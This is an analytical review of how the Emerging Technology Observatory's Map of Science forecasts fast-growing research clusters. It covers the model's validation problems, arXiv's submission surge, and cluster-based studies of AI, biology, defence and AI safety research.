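CSET had already funded work on a better model. Boyack and Klavans (2022) released 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*. In a later study of the same number of clusters, Boyack raised the accuracy score from 32.2 to 39.6, partly by making separate predictions for each of 26 fields. The best indicators varied considerably between fields, which suggests a single set of four weights was too simple.

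ETO considered improving the probit model but chose a neural network instead, reporting "huge gains in predictive power." The network uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, publication history, document types and number of collaborations between countries. An analyst could break down the old score by hand, as in the table above, but has no comparably simple way to see why the network flags a cluster.

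ETO trained the network on forecasts from each year between 2015 and 2022. Because the forecasts cover three years, 2022 was the latest year with a known outcome. Many features use data from the previous 15 years, so the data start in 2000. ETO used 80% of the clusters for training and kept 20% for testing. Since fewer than 9% of clusters were extreme growers, a model could be more than 91% accurate by never predicting extreme growth. To prevent this, ETO repeated the extreme growers in the training set until the two classes were better balanced (upsampling).

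The network now flags about 8% of clusters, or roughly 7,000. Forecasts from the July 2026 update use data through 2025 and cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully score them until 2029.

Splitting the data by cluster ensures that the network is never tested on a cluster it saw in training, but the training and test clusters cover the same years. Suppose two neighbouring clusters on language models both grew quickly after 2020, one in the training set and the other in the test set. The network could learn from the first that such clusters grew quickly in those years, and use that to predict the growth of the second. In a real forecast, it couldn't do this because the outcomes for those years wouldn't be known yet. A stricter test would train the network on forecasts from 2015 to 2019, whose outcomes were known by 2022, and test it on forecasts from 2022.

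The clusters also skew the network's training data. Because the Emerging Technology Observatory last rebuilt them in December 2025, a training example from 2015 describes a cluster whose boundaries reflect ten more years of research. CSET dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles, so a topic that stopped growing at 30 has no cluster, while one that grew rapidly after 2015 probably has its own. The data therefore include too many successes among small, young topics, and the network may overestimate the growth of similar topics today.

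Klavans and colleagues faced a similar problem and thought it was minor. They calculated that new citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to a different cluster each year. This is reassuring for large, settled fields, but 1% a year could add up to nearly 10% over a decade, and the papers that move may well be concentrated in new fields, where forecasts matter most. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured the effect on forecast accuracy.

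Their own results give more reason to doubt the current forecast. In both sets of clusters, at least 5% grew extremely when the forecast year was three or more years before the clusters were built. In the older set, which they could follow for longer, that share fell steeply for later forecast years. They suspected that new papers were mostly joining large clusters, leaving few for small ones. ETO's training years all fall at least three years before the December 2025 rebuild, but the current forecast starts from 2025. If the drop recurs, far fewer than 8% of clusters will grow extremely, and many of the flagged clusters will not, however well the network did in testing. It may not recur, because the older set came from an earlier clustering algorithm.

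### More papers without more findings

Even a perfect forecast would predict only the number of papers. A cluster can grow because researchers are making discoveries, because its topic is fashionable, or because the same amount of work now produces more articles.

The last of these has become more likely with AI. Writing on behalf of arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier. 闻乐 (2026), reporting on the statement for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, writes that arXiv also complained of "thin papers" with little content and "salami papers", which split one study into several submissions.

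Using publication share instead of raw counts does not solve this problem, because output has grown faster in some fields than in others. 闻乐 reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. The AI category therefore roughly tripled relative to the rest of arXiv, which is growth of about 73% a year. Some of that growth is surely new research, but the counts cannot show how much. Sliced papers are especially hard to detect in the Map because they are likely to cite one another and use similar wording, which would place them in the same cluster.

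The surge may also make the network's forecasts less accurate. The network was trained on forecast years that ended in 2022, before most of this increase, and its features include publication counts and document types such as preprints. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. Clusters that depend heavily on preprints could now slow down even if the research behind them does not.

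## How analysts use the Map to find fast-growing AI research

ETO's analysts usually begin a search with filters for growth and size. For *Red-hot topics in AI research*, posted on 2 May 2024, they set the minimum growth rating at 90 and the minimum size at 2,000 articles from the past five years. Of the nearly 86,000 clusters then in the Map, 39 qualified. Adding the AI subject filter left 21. Those clusters were based only on citations and have since been replaced, so the same search would give a different list today.

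The size filter removed over 99% of the roughly 8,600 clusters with a growth rating of 90 or more, which by definition make up about a tenth of all clusters. Most clusters hold only hundreds of articles, so this search can find only huge fields that are still growing fast. A new topic with 400 articles would not appear even if it had doubled every year. ETO points out that over half of the 39 clusters were related to AI, but that finding applies only to the very largest clusters, and the AI filter accepts clusters in which as few as 10% of the articles are about AI.

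The meaning of the growth rating may also have changed. In 2024, ETO described it as comparing the proportion of recent articles in each cluster, but it now defines the rating by growth over the past three years. A cluster that began four years ago and has gained 200 articles every year since would rate highly under the first definition, because all its articles are recent, but poorly under the second, because its yearly output isn't growing. If the calculation changed along with the description, ratings from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable.

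The largest body of work in the 2024 results was on large language models. Other clusters covered diffusion models, which generate images and other media, and federated learning, which trains a shared model on data held in many places without pooling it. Some were about applying AI to plant diseases, lithium-ion batteries or computer code. Several dealt with safety and security, including attacks on facial recognition and models that leak their training data. Few of these topics would have surprised anyone who followed AI in 2024, as expected from a search for very large fields.

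### Combining AI with other subjects

ETO has used different thresholds in later searches that combine AI with a second subject.

| Search | Date | Clusters used | Minimum articles in five years | Minimum growth rating | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | May 2024 | Old | 2,000 | 90 | 21 |
| AI and biology | July 2024 | Old | 500 | 75 | 15 |
| AI and cybersecurity | May 2026 | New | 1,000 | 90 | 8 |
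| AI and bioinformatics | June 2026 | New | 500 | 80 | 14 |

ETO encourages users to experiment with these numbers, and may have chosen them partly to keep the list short enough to read. Readers therefore cannot use the last column to judge whether AI is spreading faster in biology than in cybersecurity.

ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* started with 84 clusters on both subjects and narrowed them to eight. The fastest-growing of these was on the security and safety of language models. Its growth rating of 99.97 puts it among the 30 or so fastest-growing clusters on the entire Map. A cluster on detecting AI-generated text had a rating of 99.77. The largest of the eight, with 5,020 articles in five years, was on privacy and security in federated learning.

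ETO then kept only clusters in which at least 10% of articles had an author at a Chinese organisation. Three of the eight qualified, two of them on federated learning, and ETO took this as a sign of significant Chinese involvement in that subfield. But 10% is a low threshold, since about 34% of articles in the AI clusters that Rahkovsky and colleagues studied in 2021 had a Chinese affiliation. It is more surprising that the other five clusters fell below it, though the Map's gaps in Chinese research may be part of the reason.

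ETO's *Hot topics in AI and bioinformatics* found 1,449 bioinformatics clusters. Of these, 110 had at least 20% AI articles, and 14 of those also met the size and growth thresholds. The 14 included clusters on protein structure, antibody design, antimicrobial resistance and cancer images. The most cited articles were related to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. One cluster was on mpox, and much of its growth probably came from the outbreak that began in 2022 rather than from any advance in AI.

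The earlier search, ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and biology*, used the old clusters and looser thresholds but also found research on protein structure, genetic data and cancer images. Broad themes like these can evidently persist when ETO rebuilds the Map, even though individual clusters do not.

In a summer 2026 post about its new forecasting model, ETO named two AI clusters that the model predicts will grow extremely fast. One covers the use of vision-language models, which process both images and text, to control robots. The other covers agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in space exploration. More than half the articles in each cluster are about AI. ETO chose the two as examples and did not rank them above the thousands of other clusters the model flags. Both were already in the 99th percentile for recent growth, so an analyst could have found them without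 the forecast.

### Which regions worked in the fields expected to grow

The 2021 study by Rahkovsky and colleagues used forecasts to compare regions and research funders. The first forecasting model predicted extreme growth in 161 of the study's 600 AI clusters between May 2020 and May 2023. The team then measured how much of each region's AI research fell in those 161 clusters.

| Region | Articles in all 600 AI clusters | Articles in the 161 flagged clusters | Share in flagged clusters |
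|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183,355 | 72,259 | 39.4% |
| China | 355,068 | 127,378 | 35.8% |
| European Union | 187,624 | 53,867 | 28.7% |
| Japan | 40,430 | 11,132 | 27.5% |
| World | 1,032,850 | 344,022 | 33.3% |

The last column shows that American researchers put a larger share of their AI work into the flagged clusters than Chinese researchers did, but China still published about 76% more articles in them. The table implies that 37% of all articles in the flagged clusters had a Chinese affiliation. The paper gives 48.6% elsewhere, possibly because that figure leaves out articles with no known country.

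It is safest to read the table as showing who was working on young, rising topics in 2020. The shares don't show that American researchers were better at choosing fields that went on to grow, because they measure activity in clusters the model predicted would grow, and most of those predictions later proved wrong.

Each region's share of the research also varied by topic. Chinese organisations contributed to 58% of the articles in a flagged cluster on object detection, but to only 1% of those in a cluster on bias and fairness, where the US share was 48%. Computer vision made up about half of the flagged clusters, compared with 12% each for language and robotics.

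To compare funders, the team counted each one as a contributor to the half of the AI clusters where it supported the largest share of papers. By chance, 26.8% of a funder's clusters would be flagged. The share was 36.2% for the European Research Council and 35.0% for the US National Science Foundation, but 21.9% for the European Commission. Rahkovsky and colleagues left open whether a greater willingness to take risks explained the difference. They also could not tell whether funders had helped start the growth or had joined after it began.

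### AI safety and trustworthy AI

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) limited their search to three areas because the boundaries of AI safety are disputed. Robustness researchers try to keep systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability researchers try to explain how models work inside. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people instead of having a programmer specify it.

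They chose their clusters in four steps:

1. They drew up keywords from three overviews of AI safety, leaving out terms that were too broad.
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, which cut the list to 13.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped clusters in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant.

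Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Regional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | United States ahead, China growing quickly |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | European Union close behind the United States, China far behind |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | United States first, European Union second, China third |

Most of the robustness papers were in one cluster on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of this topic had drawn attention away from related problems. They suggested that the EU's privacy law, which may give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, had encouraged European work on interpretability. Reward learning had the weakest connection to safety, since much of the work was just about making robots more responsive to their users.

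The reading steps made the list more accurate but more subjective. For one reward learning cluster, the brief's estimate of the relevant share is 81% in one table and 56% in another. Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, including superintelligence. They described it separately because most of it was not technical research. A reader interested in those long-term risks who looked only at the main eight clusters would have missed much of the literature.

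In *Who Cares About Trust?* (2023), Toney and Probasco relied more on keywords. They took 13 terms, such as "fairness", "privacy" and "safety", from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. At least one of the terms appeared in 322,209 AI papers. In 18 clusters, at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the terms. Six of these clusters were on adversarial attacks and four on deep learning. The others covered subjects such as explainable AI, algorithmic fairness and the security of robots. Three clusters, on adversarial attacks, federated learning and explainable AI, grew especially fast from about 2017.

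This method favours specialist terms. "Reliability" appeared in AI papers across 15,103 clusters, and "fairness" in only 958, so work on fairness is more likely than work on reliability to be concentrated enough to pass the 25% threshold. According to ETO's August 2023 follow-up, *Who cares about trust?*, the 18 clusters held 29,858 articles from the previous five years, and most of the clusters were in the top quarter for growth.

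Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend heavily on the method. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters held about 0.8% of the papers in all AI clusters. Toney and Probasco found their keywords in 14% of AI papers, but knew many of those papers had nothing to do with trustworthy AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (April 2025) used the AI safety classifier and put the share at about 2%, or 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023.

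Both cluster studies are now out of date, because their clusters no longer exist and safety research has grown a great deal. The latest figures come from the Research Almanac, an ETO dashboard that counts articles directly instead of using clusters. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles with a US affiliation from 2019 to 2024 (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with a Chinese one (12%). Over that period, annual output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China. The US lead is larger among the most cited articles, with 30% to China's 16%.

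At least part of the fall in the US share of AI safety research must come from changes in the data. The share was 40% for 2017 to 2022 in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, then 30% for 2018 to 2023, and is now 21%. Thirty percent of 45,000 articles is about 13,500, which is more than the 11,829 in the latest count. Replacing 2018 with 2024, a much busier year for AI safety, should have raised the number. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation records, which may explain the drop. Growth rates within one release are a better guide than shares from different releases.

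### A trial with defence experts

Searches by growth and size show which fields are growing fast, but not which matter to a particular organisation. In their December 2024 study for CSET, Probasco and Schoeberl started instead from papers by authors affiliated with the US Department of Defense. They avoided keywords because these would favour topics the experts already knew.

At least one Defense Department paper appeared in 34,387 of the Map's 85,643 clusters. Probasco and Schoeberl kept a cluster if it met all of these conditions:

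- a department paper was among its core or most cited articles;
- papers in other clusters cited at least one of its department papers;
- it ranked in the top fifth for citations from other clusters, which they took as a sign that its ideas were spreading;
- at least half its papers were about AI.

This left 17 clusters, within the limit of 20 they thought experts could review. They had also considered picking the clusters with the highest concentration of department papers, but those mostly covered familiar military subjects such as recognising targets in infrared images.

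Six people with experience of the department and its uses of AI received the list a week before a group discussion. They had to consider which clusters were relevant to the military, which were surprising and what was missing.

The experts were largely unfamiliar with the research in cluster 1994, on forging images and detecting forgeries, and thought it could matter for disinformation, clandestine operations and attacks on AI systems. They also connected eight clusters on robots and navigation, and saw signs of progress that could affect military drones. They learned nothing from a cluster on deep neural networks because it was too general. Probasco and Schoeberl thought they might have favoured such basic research by requiring at least 50% of a cluster's papers to be AI papers, and suggested trying clusters with a smaller share.

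The experts also noticed that large language models were missing. The authors explained that papers lag behind discoveries and take time to form clusters, and acknowledged that their selection criteria had excluded the subject. The criteria probably mattered more than the lag, because ETO's search in May 2024 had already found a huge language model cluster in the Map. Such a cluster could make this list only if a Defense Department paper was among its core or most cited articles. An organisation that starts from its own papers will tend to miss important fields in which it has done little influential work.

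The experts also found the key phrases useful only as shorthand, and had to read titles and abstracts to understand what a cluster was about. Probasco and Schoeberl suggested using language models to summarise clusters, as ETO now does.

Participants found the discussion worthwhile, but those with the largest professional networks had less use for the method. One thought it would suit organisations that could not afford extensive searches for new technology. This was a single discussion among six people, with no comparison group, so it shows that the Map can prompt useful questions but not that the Map finds more than experts would on their own.

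### Cluster numbers need a version

The same cluster number can refer to different topics in different versions of the Map, so anyone following up these studies needs to check which version a number comes from. Cluster 5167 covers neural radiance fields in Probasco and Schoeberl's list, but in ETO's post from seven months earlier it covers using machine learning to diagnose plant diseases. Both texts describe a Map with about 86,000 clusters, so readers can't use the Map's size to tell the versions apart.

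A citation should therefore give the Map's version, the date of access and the cluster's subject, ideally with the titles of one or two core articles. The web links in Probasco and Schoeberl's list include "version=2", which at least identifies the version they used. An update in August 2021 replaced Toner and Acharya's clusters before publication, so they printed the number of the most similar new cluster beside each old number. For example, they paired cluster 3735, on adversarial examples, with 2381. Readers can use that table to work out that at least four of their eight clusters have close counterparts among the 18 that Toney and Probasco selected.
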